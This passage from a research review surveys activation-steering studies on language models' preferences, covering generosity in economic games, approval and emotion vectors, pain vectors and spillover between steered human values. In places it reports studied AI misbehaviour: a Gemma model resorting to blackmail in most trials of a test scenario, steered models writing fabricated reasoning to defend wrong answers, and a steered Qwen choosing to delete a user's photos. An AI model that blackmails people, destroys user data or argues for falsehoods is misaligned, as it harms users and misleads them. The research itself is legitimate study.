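The exception is the responder in the Ultimatum Game, who states the smallest share of $100 that they would accept. If the offer is lower, both players get nothing. Positive steering raised Llama's minimum, although an altruistic responder has no reason to demand much, since rejecting an offer also costs the other player money. A dislike of unequal payoffs or a tendency to choose numbers near the middle of the range could explain the increase, but concern for the other player could not. Zhang and colleagues describe the direction as "generous or fairness-oriented", which is more accurate than the altruism in their title.

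Two versions of the Dictator Game could distinguish a preference for equal payoffs from a tendency to give half. In one, the recipient gets four times the amount given, so giving 20 out of 100 makes the payoffs equal. In the other, the recipient gets a quarter of the amount given, so equal payoffs require giving 80. Gifts clustered at those two amounts would suggest a preference for equality, while gifts clustered at 50 in both versions would suggest a tendency to give half. Positive steering increased the amount given in both versions, but the paper shows only the distributions, without averages.

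### Numbers, risk and patience

As a placebo, the researchers steered Llama on three reasoning puzzles that also require a whole number, and its answers barely changed. In one, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 8 days, and Llama has to work out when they cover half of it (after 7). So the vector doesn't just push every answer up or down. The simplest version of the number explanation, a fixed attraction to "50", also fits poorly with the Public Goods Game, where the budget is only $20.

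The placebo is weaker than it looks, however, because a puzzle, unlike a gift, has one right answer. If Llama is equally likely to give 0 or 50, steering that shifts the log-odds between them by 2 raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 88%. If Llama gives the right answer to a puzzle with 99.9% probability, the same shift lowers that only to 99.3%. A fairer placebo would leave the model free to choose a number but remove the other person. Another useful test, which none of the eight variants includes, would be to ask for the amount that Llama keeps, so that a more generous answer would be a smaller number.

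Two further tasks come close to that fairer placebo. In one, Llama decides how much of $100 to put into an asset that is equally likely to double in value or become worthless. In the other, it decides how much to lock away for a year at 10% interest. If the vector affects only social preferences, it should change neither answer. The supplement plots the answers with and without steering, but the paper doesn't report the size or direction of any change or draw a conclusion from the plots. It mentions them only as "analogous steering experiments", right after the successful transfers. It is therefore unclear whether the vector also changes attitudes to risk and time, and the paper's claim to a specifically social effect depends mainly on the three puzzles.

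Leng and Nguyen tested the reverse effect in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* by steering several models along a direction for risk. This also changed how patient the models were, but they gave only slightly less in dictator games, and the size of that change varied between models. The researchers conclude that social motives are largely separate from risk preferences. A generosity vector could still affect risk-taking, because it may contain components that a risk vector lacks.

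### A selfish character or a selfish preference

The words "generous" and "selfish" describe a character, so the vector may carry an instruction to play one. Testing for transfer between games can't show whether it does, because a model playing a selfish character would act selfishly in all of them. In the work on risk, vectors built from instructions depended more on cues about quantity than vectors built from the model's own choices. Building a vector for giving from Llama's own choices would mean comparing its activations before large and small gifts, using only the neutral prompt.

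Some roles have little effect. Cook and colleagues found that demographic and social personas changed allocations less than rewording the task or steering did, and in Ma's unsteered trials neither the persona's gender nor its age had a clear effect. A word that names the motive evidently has a much larger effect.

Longer answers show more clearly what such a vector changes. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charity and helping coworkers, under instructions to be altruistic or not. They used the average difference in activations between the two conditions as their vector, then asked the model for a decision and a short justification in six games. In the Dictator Game, the model gave $15 of $100 without steering and up to $55 with it. Features for "0" and "50" are unlikely to explain this increase, since the vector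 came from written answers to dilemmas, and a preference for equality would not require giving more than half.

Negative steering had little effect, and strong negative steering even increased the gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. The models' starting points probably matter too. Llama already gave nearly half, so its gifts had more room to fall and less room to rise than Qwen's, which started at $15.

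The justifications also changed, but not always by the same amount or in the same direction as the money. In a game where the model had previously cost the other player $100, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave its answers, but increased the compensation it offered by only half. A second vector, for forgiveness, made Qwen's answers sound more forgiving after a betrayal in the Trust Game, yet Qwen sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps, with around $30 as a first sign of trust. In that game, the vector gave more control over how forgiving the model sounded than over how forgivingly it acted. The Llama study can't show this kind of difference because its answers were single numbers.

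Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others, and these changed its predictions about the other player more than the vectors for its own conduct did. In the Trust Game, sending money is profitable if the other player returns more than a third of what they receive, so Llama may have sent more partly because steering made it expect more money back.

### A different intervention on the same model

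Ma tried to control something narrower in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a persona's gender on its gifts. Let v be the difference between the average activations for female and male personas, after removing what it shares with the other variables, and d the difference between activations when the model gives half and when it gives nothing. Ma steered with multiples of

p = (v·d / ‖d‖²) d,

which is the part of v that lies along d. There were 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, with 1,000 trials for each.

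In 320 cases (17%), female personas differed significantly from male ones in how often they gave anything. All but five of these differences were positive, even when Ma steered away from "female", and steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the result. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model. The other variables were unaffected in 284 of the 320 cases, which Ma counts as evidence of selective control.

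A simpler explanation is that the steering had no effect on the gender gap. The vector p is only a multiple of d, so it pushes male and female personas equally towards or away from giving. It might change average giving, but there is no reason for it to change the gap.

The results also look like chance. Without steering, the estimated effect of a female persona was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that were the true effect and steering did nothing, about 20% of repeat experiments would find a significant positive difference, and almost none a significant negative one. The number of usable trials per combination also varied about as much as chance predicts, with a standard deviation of 15.3, compared with 15.4 from random variation alone.

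Ma's experiment is therefore not evidence against the features that Zhang and colleagues found. A closer comparison would be to add d itself, at full length, and measure average giving. Because d comes from the model's own choices and not from a word like "selfish", this test would also help to distinguish a preference from a role.

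## Directions for approval and emotion that shift choices

The steering vectors for tasks, gambles and gifts came from material close to the choice under study. Steering along more general directions, such as approval, fear or contentment, can also shift choices. The best-studied approval direction also changes what a model accepts as true, which is a problem when the aim is to change only a preference.

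### One axis for liking and agreeing

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." To build the axis they used 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported about half, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Principal component analysis then gave the direction along which these activations varied most. With hᵢ for the activation of statement i and m for the average, it is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

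Σᵢ ((hᵢ − m)·v)².

The formula doesn't use the model's answers, so the balance of support and opposition matters. If the model had supported nearly everything, the largest variation would probably have come from something else, such as the topic. At layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's support. The direction was also fairly similar (r = 0.761) to one built from ratings of 0 to 9, so it doesn't only track the letter "A". Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis, where valence is how good or bad something seems and assent is agreement with a claim.

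Steering along the axis changed the model's support for the value statements and its judgements of whether news headlines were positive or negative. In another test, where the model only had to pick one of two words, steering changed its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana". Steering apparently affects the choice only when the options differ in valence.

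The size of these effects is unclear from the paper. It reports a slope of 0.839 for the value ratings and 0.734 for the two-way headline judgements, with answers scaled from 0 to 1 and eleven steering strengths from −1 to 1. But the steepest possible slope on those scales is about 0.68, for a model that answers 0 at every negative strength and 1 at every positive one. The reported slopes are therefore probably standardised, which would make them correlations. Steering strength would then account for about 70% of the variation in the value ratings and 54% in the headline judgements. That would be strong control, but we can't work out from these figures how many answers moved from one half of the scale to the other.

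To compare liking with agreement, the researchers asked whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong, and built a second axis from those activations. The two axes overlap a lot but are not the same. The statements' positions on them correlated at 0.995, but in the supplement, the correlation between the vectors themselves is only 0.640. The positions correlate more strongly because the statements form two groups, and any two directions that separate the same groups will place the statements in much the same way. For an axis built from the valence of single words, the corresponding figures are 0.964 and 0.556. A push along one of these vectors would therefore move activations roughly 60% as far along another.

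The second axis is better described as "assent" than "truth". Gemma-2-9B judged statements about the alphabet correctly only 51% of the time. Positions along the axis perfectly separated the model's "right" answers from its "wrong" ones, but were much less accurate at separating true statements from false ones (an AUC of 0.706, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Steering towards or away from assent also changed factual answers. Qwen2.5-14B normally put 95% of word pairs in the correct alphabetical order and answered 83% of general-knowledge questions correctly, writing out its reasoning first. At full strength, steering against the correct answer lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 6.77 on the first task and 6.01 on the second, which would leave only 1 or 2% correct. The model's reasoning also changed to support the wrong answers. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes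 before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Such consistent but false arguments became more common in all eight models tested.

On this evidence, steering approval also shifts factual judgement, at least when the model has to accept or reject a claim. Lu and colleagues predict little effect on questions that don't require this, such as what the sum of 3 and 8 is. The Gemma preference direction also separates true statements from false ones, so steering along it could plausibly have a similar side effect.

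### Emotion vectors in open models

In a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known emotion vectors. That model's weights are not public, so others have tried to repeat the work on open models. Most of these attempts are small projects, so their results are only modest evidence.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, computed emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B from 205,200 generated stories that each conveyed an emotion without naming it. There were 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. For each vector, Hong took the emotion's average activation, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also vary strongly in neutral dialogue.

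Hong then offered the model every pair from a list of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of D points corresponds to a choice probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Helpful activities averaged 1,292 points and misaligned ones 621, so the model would be expected to choose a typical helpful activity over a typical misaligned one about 98% of the time. The emotion vectors predicted these ratings fairly well. For 139 of the 171 emotions, activation along the vector had a correlation with the rating above 0.3 or below -0.3. "Satisfied", "content" and "soothed" had the strongest positive correlations, and "repulsed", "disgusted" and "revolted" had the strongest negative ones.

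Steering with emotion vectors mostly moved ratings in the wrong direction. Hong added each of 35 vectors on the tokens of half the activities, scaled to half the length of a typical activation. Only 3 of the 35 shifted the ratings of those activities as expected, with pleasant emotions raising them and unpleasant ones lowering them. "Content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points on average, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. These shifts are tiny, since 4.6 points turn a 50% chance of being chosen into 49.3%. Still, the better an emotion had predicted liking, the more it lowered the ratings (r = −0.962).

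Hong attributes the reversal to safety training. In this explanation, a pleasant emotion makes Llama favour helpful activities a little more and unsafe ones much less, so the average falls. But an earlier run on the same model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, counts against this. All ten of the emotions checked in that run had the expected effect, according to *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's post about the project. The safety training was the same both times, so a difference in the vectors or in how Hong applied them is a more likely cause.

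Hong attributes the small shifts to Llama's weak preferences. That seems backwards, because steering of a given strength should change weak preferences more easily than strong ones. A more likely cause is that Hong steered too late in the network, at layer 21 of 32, about two thirds of the way through. In Gemma-3-27B, steering on task tokens stopped working a little past halfway. There may also be a mistake in the code or the labels, since Hong's report gives cosine similarities of up to 2.0 and a cosine can't exceed 1.

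*Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma-4-31B, used 171,000 stories and found that emotion vectors differed mainly in pleasantness at all 11 layers examined. It didn't rank preferences. It tested steering in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with calm added, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted. The order is as expected, but even the largest gap, 9 points between adding and subtracting calm, is slightly less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

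The scholarly replications found so far focus on the vectors themselves. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a workshop paper, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The main axis of their emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.83 and 0.76. However, the direction for pleasantness changed from layer to layer, so a vector computed at one layer may not work at another. They left steering to future work. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models, and the activity of the target emotion moved in the expected direction in all of them. This confirms that the vectors take effect, but doesn't show whether they change choices.

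Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured choices in gambles like those in the risk experiments. Their model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned in writing before it answered, and without steering it followed the average payoff closely. A fear vector made it more cautious, but it still responded to the payoffs, whereas a prompt to feel afraid almost entirely stopped it from gambling. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting, and both made the model's choices slightly less consistent. Written reasoning evidently doesn't protect a model from such steering, since the researchers found that on many tasks steering had largely superficial effects unless the model reasoned first.

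### Points against pain and pleasure

Emotional content in the prompt can also shift a model's choices. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling and colleagues (2024) told models to maximise their points in a simple game, then said that the best-scoring option would cause pain or that a lower-scoring one would bring pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave up points in most answers to at least one version of the game once the stated intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity.

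These choices could come from an internal variable for pain or from a learned response to the word "pain". In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined Gemma-2-9B's activations as it played the game. Probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the first layers, which is unsurprising because the prompts contain those words. A classifier based on word counts scored an AUC of only 0.741, but this baseline is doubtful because counting "pain" and "pleasure" should also have separated the prompts perfectly.

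In Bianco and Shiller's experiment, option 3 earned the most points but came with pain, while option 2 came with pleasure. The log-odds of "2" against "3" averaged 1.25, or a 78% chance of choosing 2. Adding a pleasure-minus-pain vector of length 200 at layer 15 raised that chance to about 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to about 42%. Small vectors had almost no effect, and at layer 13 large ones had the opposite effect. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the log-odds by only 0.125. Adding or subtracting the vector could thus shift the choice considerably even though removing the direction barely changed it, much as with Gemma-3-27B's preference direction. However, Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, and the choice may depend on later ones.

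Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, instead steered with a difference-of-means vector for pain, built from painful situations and matched controls. They offered a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one that would delete the user's poems and photos of their children and one that would do nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering, but chose it 13% of the time with a random vector and 75% of the time with the pain vector.

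A wish for relief doesn't explain this. Adding the words "relieves your pain" to the deletion button lowered the rate to 55%, and the model chose a harmless relief button less often with steering (56%) than without it (86%). Tagliabue and colleagues then asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions. Steering may have made it more likely to name whatever was harmful, so they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. The vector's label is also open to doubt. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), steering with a pain direction produced words such as "worthless" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain.

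Steering with the pain vector did not impair factual recall. The model answered 138 of 200 questions correctly with the vector and 137 without steering. This fits Lu and colleagues' prediction, since recalling a fact doesn't require the model to accept or reject a claim.

### A changed reading or a changed preference

The main objection to these experiments is that a vector may change how a model reads an option without changing its preferences. Suppose a model prefers gentle activities, and steering with contentment makes it read skydiving as a gentle outing. It will then choose skydiving more often, even though its preferences are the same. The choice depends on U(r(x)), where r is the model's reading of the text x and U is the value it gives to that reading. We can't tell from a shift in choices alone whether r or U has changed. The alphabet experiment illustrates the problem, because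 steering there led the model to misstate a simple fact. Someone who tries to edit a model's values this way might only be giving it false beliefs about its options.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. An unsteered model first writes about visiting two zones with meaningless names. The researchers then feed the same text back in and add a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states only during the visits to one zone. Finally, they switch the steering off and ask the model where it would like to continue. The words are the same in every condition, so any effect must come from what the model stored while processing them. Pleasant steering made a zone more attractive in five of seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, but the researchers steered it only at layer 31, rather than at layer 23, where its preference direction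 has the largest effect.

When asked which zone to avoid, all five models showed the reverse effect. A vector that only made a zone more salient would have made the model name it in answer to both questions, as the pain vector often did with the harmful button. Most models could still repeat their passages word for word, so the steering hadn't garbled the content.

The remaining tests suggest that steering changed how the model sees the zone rather than the model's own taste. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits as those of a person called Maya, and steering on Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering on its own visits had. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. The model's predictions for Sam, who had never been to either zone, moved at least as much as its own choice, though a change in the model's own taste would give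 no reason to expect Sam to choose differently. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the vector mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which can inform anyone's choice. On that account, the model now treats the zone as a good place and may choose it because it ordinarily prefers good places.

A sharper test would make Sam dislike pleasant places. The model should then predict that Sam will avoid the zone if steering makes it seem pleasant, but choose it if steering adds value to it directly. The Gemma preference direction has passed a similar test, since it raised the steered task's chances of being chosen even under characters with opposite tastes, though salience could also explain that. Plain questions about the options during steering, such as how dangerous an activity is or what a button deletes, would also help, because wrong answers would be direct evidence that steering changed how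 the model reads the options.

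## Steering human values and the spillover between them

Steering along an approval direction changed what a model accepted as true as well as what it favoured. Steering human values such as tradition, security and benevolence poses a related problem, because these values are connected in people. Someone who cares a lot about tradition usually also cares about following rules. If steering a model towards tradition also makes it favour following rules, the steering vector may be faulty, or the model may have learned from human writing which values go together.

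Researchers disagree about whether spillover between values is a fault. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, treat it as one and derive a correction. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, expect a good steering vector to affect related values and judge a vector worse if it doesn't.

### Two maps of human values

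The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Abootorabi and colleagues use a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart by the shorter route, the theory's prediction for how similar they are is

T = cos(18° × k).

Caring for members of one's own group is next to concern for all people on the circle, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. Dominance over others is ten steps from caring, which gives −1. Values five steps apart have a predicted similarity of 0, so they neither support nor oppose each other. People's questionnaire answers fit the circle only approximately.

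The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs. A second map, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, uses the answers to place each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and whether children should learn obedience or independence. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about security, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust in other people.

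### Steering along one cultural axis

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three small models along one of these axes at a time. They turned ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas, each with two possible answers. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They randomised the order of the options and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". The steering vector for each axis was the mean difference in activations when the same dilemmas were followed by one answer rather than the other.

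The researchers measured spillover with an entanglement ratio,

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|.

A value of 0 means that steering moved the model only along the intended axis, and a value of 1 means that it moved the model equally far along both axes. The averages were 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.77 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.81 for Qwen-3-4B. At 0.77, steering that moves Gemma one unit towards self-expression also moves it 0.77 units along the axis between traditional and secular values. Its path on the map is then about 38 degrees away from the intended direction, compared with 45 degrees for a value of 1.

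Adding a written profile of a typical person from the target country lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama, but only to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. The ratio also depended on the setting. For Llama with the profile, it was 0.36 in legal dilemmas and 0.83 in workplace ones.

Dang and colleagues note that the two axes also correlate across countries, at r = 0.474, and suggest that the models reflect a real connection between the values. But this correlation is too weak to explain all of the spillover. If both axes are measured in standard deviations, a country that is one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.474 units higher on the other. A model that copied this pattern would have an entanglement ratio of about 0.47, and the observed ratios are at least 1.5 times as large. Countries' positions on one axis also account for only 22% of the variation on the other, so many countries don't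 follow the pattern.

Even the figure of 0.474 is an uncertain benchmark. The researchers place a model on the map by combining its answers to all ten questions, using weights from a varimax-rotated factor analysis of the survey. Such an analysis normally produces axes that are uncorrelated in the data used to fit it, so the figure may describe simpler averages of the answers. If it does, the right benchmark for this map would be closer to zero. The method could also create some spillover by itself. If a question about abortion has some weight on both axes, changing only that answer moves the model along both.

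Another weakness of the ratio is that it uses absolute values, so random movement along the other axis always raises it instead of canceling out. Measuring the ratio for a random vector would show how much this matters. The paths plotted on the map are better evidence of a real connection, because steering along either axis moved the models along nearly the same curve.

The dilemmas may also not measure the same things as the survey. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese participants both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and found a significant relationship for six of the ten questions. For trust, one of the six, the correlation was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in the survey apparently tended to choose the less trusting option in the dilemmas.

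### How closely steering follows the circle

With 20 values, researchers can check whether spillover has the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one that is neutral towards it. They used each of seven methods to build a steering vector for every value, subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, and compared the similarity of every pair with the theory's prediction.

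Four of the methods derive the vector from differences in activations. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (the model before instruction training), the rank correlation between their similarities and the predicted ones ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. A method using SAE features had the highest correlation, and the plain mean difference reached 0.46. The other three methods train a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely, and their correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 0.31 to 0.50 for the first group and −0.05 to 0.11 for the second.

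A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings, so the circle describes even the best set of vectors only loosely. The fit was worse in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the kind of model people actually use, where the correlation fell to 0.33 for the SAE method and 0.24 for the mean difference. The paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty, because their calculation treats 190 pairs as independent when all of them come from the same 20 vectors.

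How the data were labelled may explain part of the fit. Most of the questions come from a collection of arguments that people could label with more than one value. If the same texts are often labelled with both caring and concern for all people, the vectors for those values will be similar even if the model does not represent any relation between them. The researchers repeated the analysis, favouring arguments with only one label, and the correlation for the mean difference fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. About half of the examples in this version still had more than one label, so a cleaner test might lower the correlation further.

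Similar vectors need not have similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured choices. They steered towards each value in turn and recorded how often the model chose the answer expressing each of the others. This gives a 20 by 20 matrix with 380 entries off the diagonal. The entry for steering towards a and testing on b is

M(a, b) = accuracy on b with steering towards a − accuracy on b without steering,

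where "accuracy" means the share of questions on which the model picks the answer expressing b. Some vectors are stronger than others, and some values are easier to shift, so the researchers subtracted the average of each row and column. They then grouped the remaining effects by distance on the circle and checked whether the average effect fell as the distance grew.

With the methods based on activation differences, steering a value generally had a larger effect on values closer to it on the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the trained vectors, it was only 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama. Each correlation uses ten averages, one for each distance, and the averaging hides a lot of noise. Each value had about 20 test questions, so a single changed answer moves an entry of the matrix by about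 5 percentage points.

The paper describes steering as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but subtracting the averages makes it impossible to tell whether opposing values fell. Suppose steering towards caring makes the model choose answers expressing other values more often, by 8 points on average, with a rise of 12 points for concern for all people and 4 points for dominance. If all values are equally easy to shift, the adjusted effects are +4 and −4. Dominance then appears suppressed, although the model chose it more often. This could easily happen here because the alternative answers are neutral, so a vector that makes the model prefer committed answers would raise every value.

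The trained vectors show that control over one value doesn't require the human pattern. On Qwen, one of them raised the choice of its target value by 9.6 points, compared with 11.7 for the mean difference and 9.4 for another method based on activation differences. The comparison is less fair on Llama, where the trained vectors gained 6.0 to 7.5 points and three of the other four methods gained 17.6 to 19.9, so weaker steering may explain some of the difference in spillover.

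### Correcting for overlapping vectors

Pan and colleagues tried to eliminate spillover. They steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and concern for future generations. They computed each value's steering vector as the average difference between the model's activations when it played someone who emphasised that value and when it answered normally.

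To predict spillover, they calculated the overlap between every pair of vectors. With each vector scaled to length 1, the overlap is the dot product

Gᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ,

and the table of all the overlaps is called the Gram matrix. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlaps ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, with the largest between social justice and future generations. Adding one unit of the social justice vector therefore also moves the activation 0.87 units along the vector for future generations.

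The correction mixes the vectors so that these unwanted movements cancel. If w lists how much emphasis the user wants on each value, ordinary steering uses w as the coefficients, while the corrected version uses

α = G⁻¹w.

For example, let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have an overlap of 0.8. The formula's coefficients for steering only towards the first value are about 2.78 and −2.22, which give a combined vector of about (1, −1.33). Its dot product with d₁ is 1 and its dot product with d₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but it is 1.67 times as long as d₁. The more the two values overlap, the longer the vector needed to affect only one of them.

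The researchers steered towards each value separately, using 200 questions. They then showed another language model a steered and an unsteered answer and asked which placed more emphasis on a given value, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means no change on average. This measures which values an answer expresses rather than what the model would choose.

| Vectors | Corrected | More emphasis on the target value | More emphasis on the other values |
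|---|---|---|---|
| Average persona difference | no | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Average persona difference | yes | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Main component of the differences | no | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Main component of the differences | yes | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| Probe weights | no | 55.5% | 49.7% |

Pan and colleagues define the net steering effect as the second-to-last column minus the last. For the persona vectors, the correction raised this effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. About four fifths of the gain came from the drop in the last column, from 49.4% to 42.9%.

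The correction made the persona vectors less selective, so the fall from 49.4% to 42.9% isn't clearly an improvement. At 49.4%, the other values were almost unchanged on average, but at 42.9% they received noticeably less emphasis than in the unsteered answers. The net steering effect doesn't reflect this loss of selectivity because it counts any decrease in the other values as a gain. The corrected main component has the best result in the table when judged by selectivity, since it had the largest effect on the target and left the other values at 49.5%. Some decrease may be unavoidable because the answers were limited to 256 tokens, and writing more about social justice leaves less room for economics.

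The uncorrected result also casts doubt on the diagnosis, because overlap between the persona vectors was a poor guide to spillover in the text, at least for this model. The average overlap was about 0.69, and steering raised the target 5.2 points above 50%. If spillover were proportional to overlap, the other values would have risen by about 3.6 points, but they fell by 0.6.

Overlap also doesn't explain why the correction works better for some values than for others. Based on a calculation from the published Gram matrix, the parts of the vectors for social justice and future generations that are independent of the other three have almost the same length, a little under half of the original. Yet the net effect was 23.2 points for social justice and 2.7 for future generations. Corrected steering towards future generations produced slightly less emphasis on that value than no steering (48.8%).

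The correction raised the net effect in nearly every setting tested, including larger sets of values. With twelve climate values, the net effect rose from 6.0 to 17.8 points, and in a separate test on medical ethics it rose from 2.5 to 14.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain for persona vectors was only about 2 or 3 points. When the user asked for several values at once, the correction improved the net effect by an average of 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A written instruction to emphasise the target value did about as well as corrected steering (16.9 points compared with 14.0), and combining the two gave 27.7.

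### What orthogonal directions can guarantee

With the correction, the added vector has exactly the requested component along each chosen direction, and none along those the user left at zero, at any steering strength. This holds only at the layer where the vector is added, because later layers process the changed activations nonlinearly and can mix the values again.

In Qwen2.5-7B, much of the spillover remained after the correction. With the persona vectors, the correction raised emphasis on the target value from 59.6% to 65.0%, but emphasis on the other values hardly changed, from 57.1% to 57.8%. Spillover therefore fell from about three quarters of the effect on the target to about half. The remaining spillover can't come from overlap between the four vectors, because the correction had removed that overlap.

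A model may also represent a value along directions other than the one the researchers chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that detects whether a question involves a value is almost perpendicular to the persona vector for the same value, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09. A push with no component along the persona vector for social justice may therefore still change other things the model represents about social justice. The correction also doesn't protect values that aren't on the list.

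Starting with nearly perpendicular directions is not enough either. The probe directions in Llama-3.2-3B overlap by at most 0.21, but as the table shows, steering with them was no more selective than steering with the uncorrected persona vectors.

If steering vectors matched Schwartz's circle perfectly, the correction would be impossible. The overlap between values at angles a and b would be

cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b,

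so all 20 vectors would lie in a single plane, and the Gram matrix of any three or more would have no inverse. In a plane, fixing the movement along two different directions already determines the movement along every other. Raising caring would necessarily lower dominance by the same amount. Actual vectors have parts outside this plane, and it is these parts that allow the correction to separate more than two values. The correction therefore relies on exactly those features of the vectors that the circle doesn't explain. Neither paper makes this point, but it shows that the two goals pull against each other: the more closely vectors copy the human pattern, the less independent control they allow.

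### Spillover without a steering vector

If spillover came only from overlapping vectors, it should disappear when researchers steer with written instructions instead. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested instructions on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-3-27B. They told each model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. A language model then ranked each answer against texts whose strength on the value being tested was already known, to produce a score from −10 to 10.

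When the instructions named two similar values, the effects roughly added up. Asking for strong emphasis on one and slight emphasis on the other moved the answers mostly toward the first, and swapping the strengths swapped the result. Opposed values interfered with each other. When the models were told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, one score usually fell much further than the other, which sometimes rose slightly. Kim and colleagues describe conformity as dominating hedonism.

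When instructions covered five values at once, the value with the strongest positive instruction largely determined the outcome. Strong support for universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, pulled benevolence towards neutral even when models were told to reject it strongly. It could also lower conformity when models were told to support conformity slightly. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and conformity is further away, so both results fit the idea that models have learned how human values go together.

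The result for conformity and hedonism is weaker evidence that the two values conflict. When steered separately, conformity barely responded to instructions in either direction, and hedonism responded well to positive instructions but poorly to negative ones. These differences alone may explain the uneven joint result. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the two single effects would help distinguish this explanation from a conflict between the values. The wording of the instructions also affects the result. In one test, telling models to reject conformity left its score at 4.7, while telling them to reject its two components, following rules and not upsetting others, lowered the score to −1.7.

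Dang and colleagues also changed the models' answers with prompts and found that the two cultural axes remained linked. Overlap between steering vectors can't explain the spillover in either study. However, Kim and colleagues used a language model to score the answers, and an answer about helping refugees may express both universalism and benevolence. Some of the apparent spillover may therefore be unavoidable in any text that expresses one of the values well.

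### Telling a fault from a copy

The effect of steering on opposed values is the clearest way to tell the two explanations apart. If the model has copied the human pattern, steering towards a value should raise neighbouring values and lower opposed ones. If the vector only makes the model more opinionated, it should raise all of them, including the opposed ones.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 77% of the variance among Pan and colleagues' four persona vectors lies along a single direction that all four share about equally, which they interpret as a general tendency to express strong opinions. Schwartz's theory doesn't predict such a component, so removing it is sensible. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of their vectors before comparing them with Schwartz's circle of values, which should remove most of any such component, and found a human-like pattern in what was left. The two groups'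 results therefore disagree partly because they describe different parts of the same kind of vector.

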